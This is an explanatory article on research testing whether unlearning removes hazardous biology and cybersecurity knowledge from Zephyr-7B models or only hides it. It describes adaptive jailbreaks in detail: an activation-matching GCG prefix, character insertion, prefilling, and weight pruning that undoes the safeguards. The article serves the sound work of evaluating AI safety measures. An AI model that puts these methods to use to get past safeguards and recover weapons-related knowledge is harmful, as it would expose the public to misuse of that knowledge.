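# Jakub Łucki's adaptive jailbreak and pruning attacks on unlearned language models

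## Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it? The two views and the test

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Computer scientists first studied it for privacy, so that when a person asks a company to delete their data, a model trained on that data loses it too. Under the field's strictest standard, the resulting model must be indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted data. AI safety researchers have since tried to use unlearning to remove whole areas of dangerous knowledge from large language models.

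Models learn harmful information because developers train them on trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from the internet and cannot filter out everything harmful. The usual remedy is safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but leaves the knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways to get around the refusals and reach that knowledge. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, so that a jailbreak cannot recover it.

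A successful unlearning score can mean that the knowledge has left the model's weights (the removal view) or that it is still there but harder to reach (the obfuscation view). Both views predict the same low score on an ordinary test, so researchers have to attack the model to tell them apart. Jakub Łucki, then a master's student at ETH Zurich, and five co-authors from ETH and Princeton did this in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, and concluded that current methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it. They put the paper online in September 2024 and presented it at two NeurIPS workshops that December, with a talk at SoLaR (on socially responsible language models) and a poster at Red Teaming GenAI. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

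### A test for dangerous knowledge

Several dozen researchers around the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, gave the removal view its fullest statement in March 2024. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), they released a test for hazardous knowledge and a method for unlearning it.

The test, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Because a public test of real weapons knowledge would spread that knowledge, Li and colleagues asked about material close to it, such as precursors and components. They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. In a later check of the proxy, Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, scored about as well on these private questions as on the public ones, both before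 and after unlearning. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user needs. A high score is less conclusive, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

An unlearning method could reach a low WMDP score by damaging the model's general abilities, so researchers also report accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still compares a new method with the one from 2024 by WMDP and MMLU accuracy on Zephyr-7B.

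Unlearning also needs two sets of text, a forget set of content to be unlearned and a retain set of content to be kept. Li and colleagues built the biology forget set from the research papers used to write the WMDP questions, and the cybersecurity one from passages on the code-sharing site GitHub. They left out the questions themselves because they aimed to unlearn a whole field from samples of it. For the retain set, they first collected ordinary biology and computing texts, but ended up using general Wikipedia articles because training on a retain set too similar to the forget set tends to restore the unlearned knowledge.

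### How RMU, NPO and DPO change a model

As text passes through a language model's layers, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token at each layer. These vectors are its activations. Li and colleagues' method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model to replace its activations with fixed noise when it meets forget-set topics. It does this by minimising the following quantity:

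$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]}_{\text{forget term}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]}_{\text{retain term}}$$

Here $M_\theta(t)$ is the vector that the model in training computes for token $t$ at one chosen layer, $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the unmodified original model's vector for that token at the same layer, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens in text $x$. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ points in a random direction, which the researchers draw once and keep fixed, and $c$ sets the noise vector's length.

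The forget term is the average squared distance between the model's activations on forget-set text and this meaningless vector. Minimising it pushes the activations towards the vector, so later layers receive noise instead of a usable representation of the topic. The retain term is the average squared distance between new and old activations on retain-set text. It penalises any change there, with weight $\alpha$. According to Łucki and colleagues, the edited model reacts strongly to keywords, and once a keyword triggers the distortion, it carries over to every later token in the prompt.

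An earlier version of the method, called CUT, steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues then found that steering them in a random direction worked just as well, because the effect came from making the activations large. This is a little hard to reconcile with the idea that the method finds particular facts and deletes them.

The other two methods work on the model's outputs. Write $r(y)$ for the logarithm of how much more likely a response $y$ has become since training began:

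$$r(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the model in training and the original give to $y$ after prompt $x$. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and increases $\log \sigma(\beta r(y_w) - \beta r(y_l))$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the original. For safety training the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is the correct answer to a hazardous question.

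Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) drops the preferred response and increases $\log \sigma(-\beta r(y))$ for forget-set answers. This trains the model to make those answers less likely without teaching it to refuse instead. NPO is related to gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse, but is more stable. In Łucki and colleagues' first trials, plain NPO still ruined the model's general abilities, so they added a retain term that keeps correct answers to harmless questions likely.

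### The case for removal

RMU sharply lowered WMDP scores with little loss on MMLU. On Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues report that WMDP-Bio accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% and WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 44.0% to 28.2%, while MMLU fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. On Yi-34B, a larger model, WMDP-Bio accuracy fell from 75.3% to 30.7% and MMLU fell two points. The three older unlearning methods they tried on Zephyr-7B did much worse. The best of them on biology lowered accuracy only to 43.8% and lost seven points on MMLU.

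Refusal training would also produce a low score, so Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations. They trained probes at every layer on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, so they concluded that RMU does more than mask the information superficially. They also tried GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an automatic search for text that makes a model comply when added to a prompt. GCG succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but it had produced only gibberish against the unlearned version after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing.

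The probe result is stronger evidence than the GCG result, but it doesn't settle whether the knowledge was removed. Probes read activations, which RMU overwrites with noise, so a probe could fail to find an answer that the weights could still produce if the noise were gone. The GCG result rests on two prompts, one from biology and one from cybersecurity, and Li and colleagues call the experiment qualitative.

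Li and colleagues' main claim was also narrower than "the knowledge is gone." It concerned models that a company serves over the internet. Attackers then have only black-box access, meaning they can send text and read the replies and the probabilities behind them, but have no access to the weights or activations. If the company lets customers train the model further, it can apply unlearning afterwards, before serving the result. For models whose weights are public, Li and colleagues claimed only that unlearning keeps people from misusing the model as released. When they trained an unlearned model further on the cybersecurity forget set, its WMDP-Cyber score recovered.

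*The WMDP Benchmark* concedes part of the opposing case, acknowledging that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because training changes only three layers. The Center for AI Safety's announcement of the paper omitted this caution and said that the method, then called CUT, "removes hazardous knowledge".

RMU was not very precise either. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about chance, and accuracy on computer security fell from 65.0% to 45.0%. Accuracy on college biology fell by only about five points. These drops could mean that RMU also removed some knowledge of neighbouring subjects, but they fit equally well with a noise trigger that responds to related vocabulary.

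### The case for hiding

Doubts appeared within months. In July 2024, in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai removed a single direction from an RMU model's activations as it ran. The model became mostly coherent again on hazardous topics and regained a large part, but not all, of its knowledge. They proposed that RMU has two components, a shallow one that adds junk to the model's activations and a deeper one that keeps some knowledge inaccessible even after the junk is removed. This middle position leaves open whether the knowledge that stayed inaccessible was deleted or only better hidden.

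In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that further training on a small amount of loosely related text could bring unlearned material back. For instance, training on public medical articles was enough to make an unlearned model produce harmful knowledge about bioweapons. This kind of evidence is hard to interpret because the new text may have taught the model some of the content again.

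Łucki and colleagues wrote their standard so as to shut out that explanation. In their view unlearning has failed if there is at least one way to recover significant accuracy that meets either of two conditions:

- it leaves the model's weights unchanged, or
- it updates the weights only with data that has little or no mutual information with the target knowledge.

A Wikipedia article on an unrelated subject has very little mutual information with text about enhancing a pathogen, meaning that one reveals almost nothing about the other. If an unlearned model starts answering questions about pathogens again after training on such articles, the articles cannot have supplied the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

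This standard is demanding because one successful attack proves that the knowledge was hidden, but removal can't be proved however many attacks fail, since the next one might work. Łucki and colleagues also set no threshold for "significant" accuracy, so a partial recovery shows that some of the knowledge survived but leaves open to dispute whether the rest did.

This standard reflects a disagreement about what unlearning is for. Under the older definition, an unlearned model's outputs should resemble those of a model that never saw the data. Łucki and colleagues find this too weak for language models, which memorise a great deal that ordinary use never brings out. They want the definition to cover either the model's internals or an adversary's attempts to extract the knowledge. They therefore left out ECO (Embedding-Corrupted Prompts), although it scored better on WMDP than any other method.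 ECO uses a separate detector to spot hazardous prompts and scrambles them before they reach the model, whose weights don't change. They consider this a safety filter rather than unlearning. A company worried only about what its customers can get out of the model might reasonably not care about the difference.

### How Łucki and colleagues tested it

All the models in the study are versions of Zephyr-7B. For RMU, Łucki and colleagues used the checkpoint (saved copy of a trained model) released by RMU's makers, so a bad reimplementation can't explain the RMU results. They trained the NPO and DPO models themselves. Both methods need questions with answers, but the WMDP forget and retain sets contain only documents, so they had a version of GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions from the documents. The DPO model learned to prefer one of 80 stock refusals to the correct answer on hazardous topics,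 and to prefer the correct answer to a refusal on harmless ones.

The DPO model is a baseline representing ordinary safety training, which researchers generally agree leaves knowledge in place. If the same attacks work in the same way on unlearned models, that undermines the claim that unlearning does something different. To keep the comparison fair, Łucki and colleagues trained the DPO model to refuse only the topics that the other methods unlearn, so its training is narrower than the safety training in a commercial chatbot.

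Łucki and colleagues assumed white-box access, which meant they could read and change a model's weights and activations. They also assumed access to the original model from before unlearning, or to an equivalent. RMU's makers had promised resistance only to attackers with much less access. Łucki and colleagues justified their assumptions on the grounds that they were asking what the weights contain and that powerful models with public weights are becoming common. Their attacks were mostly adaptive, meaning designed around how a particular defence works. The attacks included an enhanced version of GCG and a pruning method, which sets selected weights to zero.

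Łucki and colleagues scored each model by the probabilities it gives to the letters A, B, C and D, counting the most probable letter as its answer. Had they scored the written replies instead, a model that refused every question would have got zero, however much it knew. They concentrated on biology because unlearning opens a much wider gap there than in cybersecurity, where the smaller gap makes results noisier. Before any attack, the four models scored as follows.

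| Model | WMDP-Bio | Points lost | MMLU | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Zephyr-7B | 64.4% | – | 58.1% | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 34.5 | 57.1% | 1.0 |
| NPO | 29.5% | 34.9 | 52.1% | 6.0 |
| DPO | 27.9% | 36.5 | 49.7% | 8.4 |

DPO, the only one of the three methods not meant to remove knowledge, has the lowest hazardous-knowledge score. With 1,273 questions, chance alone moves each score by a point or so, and the three protected models score about the same. A WMDP score near 25% is therefore not by itself evidence of removal, even when the scoring method bypasses refusals. RMU's advantage at this stage is its higher MMLU score. Part of that advantage may reflect tuning, since RMU's developers had optimised their own checkpoint, while Łucki and colleagues ran only a limited search for good NPO and DPO settings.

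Since each method starts from a slightly different score, a common scale helps in comparing attacks. The recovered share is the accuracy an attack regains divided by the accuracy the protection took away:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{accuracy after attack} - \text{accuracy with protection}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy with protection}}$$

If an attack lifts the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 50%, it regains 20.1 of the 34.5 lost points, a recovered share of 58%. A share of 0% means the attack recovered no accuracy, and 100% means the model is back at its original score. Correcting for lucky guesses doesn't change this share, because the standard correction subtracts 25 points from each accuracy and divides by 0.75, and both steps cancel out of the fraction.

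## Why the standard jailbreak failed and how the adapted one worked

Li and colleagues got only gibberish when they ran GCG on their unlearned model, and they took this as a sign that unlearning holds up under attack. This follows only if GCG would have succeeded had the knowledge still been there. That is reasonable to assume for a model trained to refuse, but not for RMU, which blocks answers in a different way.

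### How standard GCG works

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, designed GCG to get past refusals automatically. The attack leaves a user's request unchanged and adds a suffix, a string of tokens that comes after it. The attacker searches for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its reply with a compliant phrase. With $q$ for the request, $s$ for the suffix and $y^*$ for the phrase, the search minimises this loss:

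$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GCG}}(s) = -\log p(y^* \mid q, s)$$

Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of the reply rather than a complete harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and the attacker might pick one the model would rarely write. They also wanted one suffix to work on many requests, which rules out a target specific to one of them. The opening is enough because a refusal-trained model that has agreed to a request and restated it usually goes on to fulfil it. A one-word target would be too short, since a suffix could make "sure" likely by changing the subject to something harmless.

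Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't improve a suffix by tiny adjustments. GCG uses the gradient to estimate how much the loss would change if the token at each position were swapped for another. The attacker lists the most promising swaps, runs the model on a random sample of them and keeps the best. Repeating this many times got Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests.

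The attack therefore depends on the gradient pointing to useful swaps and on the model continuing properly from a compliant opening, and RMU prevents both.

### What a keyword does to an RMU model

Łucki and colleagues first chatted with the RMU model. When they asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the reply opened with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelt a word, drifted into meaningless phrases and ended in repeated fragments. Questions that mentioned viruses or pathogens produced the same breakdown. The model had no trouble with harmless subjects, but the topic word alone set off the noise, whether the user was worried or malicious. Łucki and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which the reply introduces more trigger words, and these add more noise.

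To see where the noise comes in, they measured the cosine similarity between the activations of different tokens in one question about microbes. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At the last layer that RMU edits, the activations of early tokens were quite different from those of later ones, with the change starting at the first piece of the word "virulence". From there on, all the activations except those of a few formatting tokens at the end had similarities above 0.8 with one another, as one would expect if the same noise vector dominated them. The original model showed no such jump in similarity.

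In a further experiment across all of WMDP-Bio, Łucki and colleagues inserted stray characters into the questions so that the model would split words into unusual tokens. Inserting characters at regular intervals made no significant difference. When they inserted them only where the activations pointed towards the noise, the RMU model came within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. The RMU model didn't necessarily regain its old score, since garbled questions are harder for any model, but the result suggests that most of the gap between the two models depends on whether the edited layers detect certain words.

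Of their tests, prefilling is the most relevant to GCG. The attacker writes the first part of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Łucki and colleagues gave the RMU model the beginnings of correct answers, of various lengths, and it still continued with gibberish. They give no success counts, so this is a qualitative finding. Prefilling directly supplies the compliant opening that GCG tries to produce over thousands of steps. If the model can't continue from part of a correct answer, a suffix that gets it to start complying won't help either. Łucki and colleagues conclude that a straightforward use of GCG is "doomed to fail".

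The suffix also comes too late in the prompt. In this kind of language model, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The suffix therefore can't remove the noise already present in the activations at an earlier keyword.

### Why the search gets no guidance

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, explain the other half of the failure, the useless gradient. They split the model at the layer where RMU adds its noise. Let $h(x)$ be the activations there for a text $x$, $g$ everything the later layers do with them, and $J$ the attacker's loss. They assume that a well-unlearned model sends every token of a hazardous text to the same noise vector $c\,\mathbf{u}$, plus a small error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$. The gradient for any token $x_i$ is then

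$$\nabla_{x_i} J\big(g(h(x))\big) \approx \nabla_{x_i} J\big(g(c\,\mathbf{u} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon})\big) \approx 0$$

Since the noise vector never changes, swapping a token can change only the error, which shrinks as the unlearning gets more accurate. The gradient is therefore near zero everywhere and gives the attacker little information about which swaps are promising.

Dang and colleagues ran no GCG attack and cite Li and colleagues' two prompts as implicit confirmation. They did measure the cosine similarity between activations on hazardous text and the noise direction, which peaked near 1 when $c$ was large enough. The assumption is still broader than what Łucki and colleagues observed, because tokens before the first keyword are not affected by the noise. This hardly matters for a suffix, but an attack could exploit it by adding text earlier in the prompt.

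Dang and colleagues write that RMU models "not only erase undesirable knowledge" but also keep it from resurfacing under attack. Their derivation supports only the second claim. It places no condition on the later layers, $g$, so the gradient would be just as flat if those layers still held every fact, and RMU's training leaves them unchanged.

In the original test, Li and colleagues had reworded their two prompts so that the unmodified Yi-34B refused to answer them. GCG was built to overcome refusal, and it quickly succeeded on that model. It failed on the unlearned model, where the obstacle was noise. The gap between the two results thus reflects two kinds of obstacle and is weak evidence of how much either model knows.

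### Matching the original model instead

Łucki and colleagues built their enhanced GCG on an attack that Thompson and Sklar (2024) described in *FLRT*. Thompson and Sklar had encountered a related problem with two strongly safety-trained models, Llama-2 and Phi-3, which could produce the compliant opening and then refuse. An attack could therefore fail even with a loss near zero. Sometimes the search had only found a prompt that contained part of the target phrase, which the model repeated before refusing.

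Thompson and Sklar's solution was to make the search target more than the opening of the model's reply. They trained a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests, then looked for added text that would make the protected model match the copy's output probabilities or activations. With this and other improvements, they reached success rates above 93% on three models, including Llama-2. Their method also kept the added text readable so that filters for random-looking prompts would miss it. Łucki and colleagues dropped that part because they had no filter to evade.

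They needed no specially trained copy for unlearned models, because the original Zephyr-7B already answers the questions. They also moved the added text to the front of the prompt. Because this prefix comes before the keywords, it can affect how the model processes them and perhaps stop the noise from starting.

The core of the attack is a loss that pulls the protected model's activations towards the original's. Let $p$ be the prefix, $q$ the question and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ the tokens of a continuation that the original model wrote. With $M^{\text{prot}}_\ell$ and $M^{\text{orig}}_\ell$ for the two models' activations at layer $\ell$, and $S$ for the set of layers compared, the loss is a mean squared distance:

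$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}(p) = \frac{1}{n\,|S|} \sum_{\ell \in S} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert M^{\text{prot}}_\ell(t_i \mid p, q, t_{<i}) - M^{\text{orig}}_\ell(t_i \mid p, q, t_{<i}) \big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $t_{<i}$ stands for the continuation up to that point. On an RMU model, noise makes this distance large, and a prefix that prevents the noise makes it small. The search can therefore measure progress long before the model writes anything legible. The attack still rewards a particular opening, but takes it from the original model's answer. Thompson and Sklar had shown why a stock phrase can be a bad choice. In one of their examples, Llama-3-8B was about 500 million times more likely to begin with "Here" than with "Sure".

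In *FLRT*, the second term leaves out $p$, so the reference model reads the request without the added text and its activations serve as a fixed target. But a prefix changes the activations of everything after it even in an unprotected model, so matching a fixed target perfectly may be impossible. Łucki and colleagues give both models the same text and recompute the target whenever the prefix changes. Any remaining distance between the two models' activations should then come from the protection.

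A drawback of the moving target is that a prefix that confused both models in the same way would also lower the loss. Łucki and colleagues accept that activations may drift from what they would be without a prefix, and justify the choice by its much better results. Benchmark accuracy guards against prefixes that only confuse the models, since these would not produce correct answers.

Two further changes apply only to RMU. The loss gives early tokens more weight, because noise that enters early persists, so a mismatch on an early token does more damage than one near the end. The comparison also covers the question's tokens, because a keyword in the question can start the noise before the answer begins.

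### How much the prefixes recovered

Łucki and colleagues optimised their attack prefixes on six WMDP questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model got wrong. They then put the prefixes in front of every question in the benchmark. The original model scores 64.4% on WMDP-Bio and 42.6% on WMDP-Cyber.

| Method | WMDP-Bio before | After | Recovered share | WMDP-Cyber before | After | Recovered share |
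|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 70% | 27.7% | 35.3% | 51% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 47% | 32.7% | 37.0% | 43% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 49.0% | 58% | 33.5% | 36.7% | 35% |

The RMU model's biology score rose by 24 percentage points, or about 300 more correct answers out of 1,273 questions. The six questions used to fit the prefix can account for half a point at most. If the reported prefix was the best of several, choosing it by its test score may have added another two or three points. Even together, these effects would explain only a small part of the gain. A prefix fitted to six questions can't contain the answers to hundreds of others, and the attack doesn't change the model's weights, so the knowledge behind most of those answers must already have been in the unlearned model. This meets the first condition of Łucki and colleagues' standard for failed unlearning.

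The cybersecurity results are weaker evidence because protection had lowered these models' scores by only 9 to 15 points. DPO's gain of 3.2 points is small enough to treat with caution.

I would be a mistake to rank the three methods by these shares.

The attack includes adjustments made only for RMU, which may be part of why RMU lost the most. The ranking of the methods also changes with the prompt format. When Łucki and colleagues wrapped the biology questions in chat markers, the recovered shares were 62% for RMU, 55% for NPO and 53% for DPO. They describe NPO as consistently more robust than the other two methods, but the results of this attack give that view little support.

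How well individual prefixes worked also depended on format. One gave 51.4% accuracy with the chat markers and 31.2% without them. An evaluator who tried that prefix only on plain questions would have seen almost no recovery and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

### Fluent answers and correct answers

Łucki and colleagues found it fairly easy to make the RMU model coherent again. With many prefixes, the model became conversational and answered WMDP questions confidently but often wrongly. To examine this, they took 24 prefixes of varying success, let the RMU model write a short continuation after each question, and measured the perplexity of the text under the original model. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model, so fluent, plausible text scores low.

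Up to about 40% accuracy, more fluent prefixes also gave higher accuracy. Above that, fluency no longer tracked accuracy. In chat format, the prefixes that gave the highest accuracy were not the most fluent, and the most fluent ones varied widely in accuracy. Without the chat markers, perplexity levelled off while accuracy kept rising.

Researchers often judge jailbreaks by searching replies for key phrases or by asking another model to grade them. On an unlearned model, either method could count a confident wrong answer as a success or miss recovered knowledge because the text is illegible. Li and colleagues could have made the second error in their GCG test, because they judged it by the written output, and a model that writes gibberish may still have begun to favour the right answers.

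Multiple-choice accuracy can also overstate how much useful knowledge an attack recovers. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* removed directions from the activations of unlearned Llama-3-8B models and examined samples of their written reasoning. Where the intervention had changed a wrong answer to the correct one, the reasoning supported that answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for a variant of RMU. The samples were small, and the figures were only 63% and 60% even on questions the models had answered correctly throughout, so much of the incoherence came from the unlearned models themselves. Still, a model that picks the right letter may be of little use to someone who needs an explanation.

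### What the comparison leaves out

Łucki and colleagues write that GCG can recover substantial accuracy "after small changes in the loss function", but this understates how much they changed. Enhanced GCG starts from a different attack, puts its text in a different place and relies on a second model. They also report no benchmark score for unmodified GCG on the same RMU model, and they don't test the changes one at a time, so the improvement might have come mostly from moving the text to the front or from the matching loss.

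The case that standard GCG fails on RMU therefore rests on a derivation, the prefilling test, and two prompts given to a larger model. These are consistent with each other, but a run of standard GCG on all of WMDP-Bio would have been better evidence than any of them. Its absence weakens the explanation of why the adapted attack worked. The conclusion that knowledge survived is much less affected, because the 24-point gain needs explaining whichever change produced it.

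A different worry is that the search is guided by a reference model that knows the answers. Some of that guidance could in principle leak into the prefix, but it came through only six questions. A more serious, practical limitation is that an attacker who has the original model can ask it directly. An attacker could also make an equivalent model by training the unlearning away, but would then no longer need a prefix. The attack is therefore much better evidence of what the weights contain than of what a real attacker would do.

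The adapted prefix failed to recover about 30% of the biology accuracy that RMU removed. Some of the underlying knowledge may be gone. But a single prefix has to work for every question, whatever its keywords and wherever they appear, so prefixes fitted to individual questions might have recovered more.

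## What pruning recovered

Łucki and colleagues' pruning attack sets a small share of the unlearned model's weights to zero, and much of the lost accuracy comes back. Unlike the prefix attack, it needs no second model to guide it. Pruning changes the model, which the prefixes did not, so the obvious explanation, that the knowledge was in the weights all along, needs more support here.

### Finding the weights behind refusal

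The method comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. Three of them later worked with Łucki. To find out which weights make Llama-2 chat models refuse harmful requests, they looked for weights that matter for refusing and for little else. Deleting those weights should produce a model that still works but no longer refuses.

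To measure how much a weight matters, they used a score called SNIP, from earlier work on shrinking neural networks. Let $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the loss on an example $x$, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's response after its prompt. The score of a weight $w$ on a dataset $D$ is

$$I_D(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left|\, w \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial w} \,\right|$$

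The gradient $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial w$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight $w$. Setting the weight to zero changes it by $-w$, so the loss changes by roughly $-w \cdot \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial w$. SNIP uses the absolute value of this estimate. The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly and considers each weight alone, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of removing millions of weights at once.

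Wei and colleagues scored every weight twice, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with ordinary answers. They then took the set difference, pruning the top-scoring weights for refusal that were not also among the top scorers for ordinary use. Łucki and colleagues used the same procedure but computed the first set of scores on the WMDP forget set and the second on MMLU.

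A toy model with four weights shows how it works. Suppose the top two weights on each list count as important.

| Weight | Forget-set score | General-use score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | Pruned |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | Kept |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Kept |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Kept |

Weights 1 and 4 top the forget-set list, and weights 2 and 4 top the general list, so only weight 1 is on the first list but not the second. Weight 4 matters just as much on hazardous text, but it is also necessary for everything else.

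When Wei and colleagues pruned the top refusal weights of the 7B model without the striking-out step, the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six ordinary language tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. With that step, they deleted under 3% of the weights, and the model complied with nearly all harmful requests while its accuracy stayed above 0.5.

### Weights that store knowledge or weights that suppress it

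Łucki and colleagues describe the pruned weights in two incompatible ways. In the method section, they write that the procedure finds neurons that "only contribute to storing hazardous knowledge". In the results section, they attribute the drop in hazardous knowledge to these same weights, and in the discussion they describe them as neurons that inhibit that knowledge.

The accuracy scores support the second description. If the pruned weights had stored the knowledge, deleting them would have lowered WMDP accuracy further, but accuracy rose. By contrast, *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) reports that removing neurons that specialised in a task sharply reduced performance on that task and hardly affected performance on others.

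Because the SNIP score is an absolute value, it is easy to confuse weights that suppress the hazardous text with weights that help produce it. Suppose weight 1 in the toy model is 0.5 and the gradient is 4. Their product is 2.0, so deleting the weight lowers the loss by about 2.0 and makes the hazardous text more likely, which means the weight was suppressing the text. If the gradient is −4, the product is −2.0 and the score is still 2.0, but deleting the weight raises the loss by about 2.0, which means the weight was helping to produce the text.

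Wei and colleagues scored weights on refusals, the behaviour they wanted to delete, but Łucki and colleagues scored them on text containing the hazardous knowledge they wanted to recover. The weights Łucki and colleagues pruned therefore probably include some that suppress that knowledge and some that store it, with the suppressing ones having the larger effect. Deleting any that store it would have reduced the recovery.

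The word "neuron" is also misleading. It usually means a unit with many incoming weights, and *Dissecting Language Models* uses it that way. Wei and colleagues use it for a single entry in a weight matrix. Łucki and colleagues, who follow their method, switch between "neurons" and "weights", but the shares they report are shares of weights.

### How much accuracy came back

Łucki and colleagues pruned 0.9% of the weights for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO. In a model with about seven billion weights, even 0.9% is more than 60 million.

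| Method | WMDP-Bio before | After | Recovered share | MMLU before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 54.0% | 70% | 57.1% | 56.5% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 40.4% | 31% | 52.1% | 50.0% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 50.4% | 62% | 49.7% | 50.4% |

General ability, as measured by MMLU, barely changed. But MMLU is not a fully independent check, because it was also used to compute the general-use scores for choosing which weights to spare.

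In cybersecurity the three methods came apart.

| Method | WMDP-Cyber before | After | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 27.7% | 41.8% | 95% |
| NPO | 32.7% | 33.1% | 4% |
| DPO | 33.5% | 33.6% | 1% |

The RMU model's accuracy ended up within a point of the original model's 42.6%, while the other two models' accuracy hardly changed. Łucki and colleagues write that pruning raised WMDP accuracy by at least 10 points for every method, but this is true only for biology. Even there, NPO gained that much only without chat markers, and with them it gained 7.6 points.

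A failed pruning attack is very weak evidence that knowledge has been removed. In cybersecurity, pruning recovered almost nothing from the DPO model, even though DPO isn't meant to remove knowledge. The NPO figures therefore don't establish real removal, although Łucki and colleagues cite NPO's general robustness as a sign of "deep unlearning". In biology, the adversarial prefix had already recovered more from the NPO model than pruning did, which is direct evidence against removal.

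Łucki and colleagues don't explain why RMU was so much easier to undo. One plausible reason is that RMU trains only three layers and penalises any change to activations on ordinary text. The weights that produce the noise should then score high on the forget set and low on MMLU, and set difference pruning removes weights with that pattern. NPO and DPO may have made more of their changes in weights that also matter for general use, which the pruning leaves in place.

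### Can deleting weights add knowledge?

Łucki and colleagues count unlearning as failed if the target knowledge can be recovered without changing the weights, or by changing them using data that have little to do with that knowledge. Pruning strictly meets neither condition. It changes the weights, although they write that all their methods except fine-tuning leave the weights unmodified, and it uses the forget set to choose which weights to delete. The argument has to rest instead on the fact that setting weights to zero adds no knowledge, so the model must have already known whatever it can answer after pruning.

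The strongest objection is that the choice of which weights to delete can itself carry information. A neural network with random, untrained weights classifies handwritten digits at chance, about 10%. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reported that a well-chosen mask, which zeroes some of the weights without changing the rest, raised accuracy to 80%. Random masks left it at chance, so the improvement came from the choice of which weights to zero. Later that year, *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* reported that such masks, called supermasks, let a random network match the performance of an ordinary dense network.

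An unlearned language model has more than enough weights for the choice of which ones to prune to encode the answers to all 1,273 biology questions. Choosing 0.9% of seven billion weights can encode around half a billion bits, and the answers, at two bits each, take up about 2,500.

Łucki and colleagues don't discuss the objection, so the reply to it rests on reasoning, not on an experiment. Researchers produce supermasks through training, either by repeatedly adjusting the mask to improve its answers on labelled examples or by deriving it from a network they have already trained. Set difference pruning computes scores from gradients and deletes weights by rank. It never checks whether a deletion improved the answers and then revises its choice of individual weights.

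The forget set, which includes the research papers behind the WMDP questions, does influence the gradients. Deleting only the weights whose removal makes that text more likely would be close to a step of training on it. But because the procedure uses the absolute value, it can't distinguish those deletions from ones that make the text less likely, so it is a very poor way of teaching a model the text.

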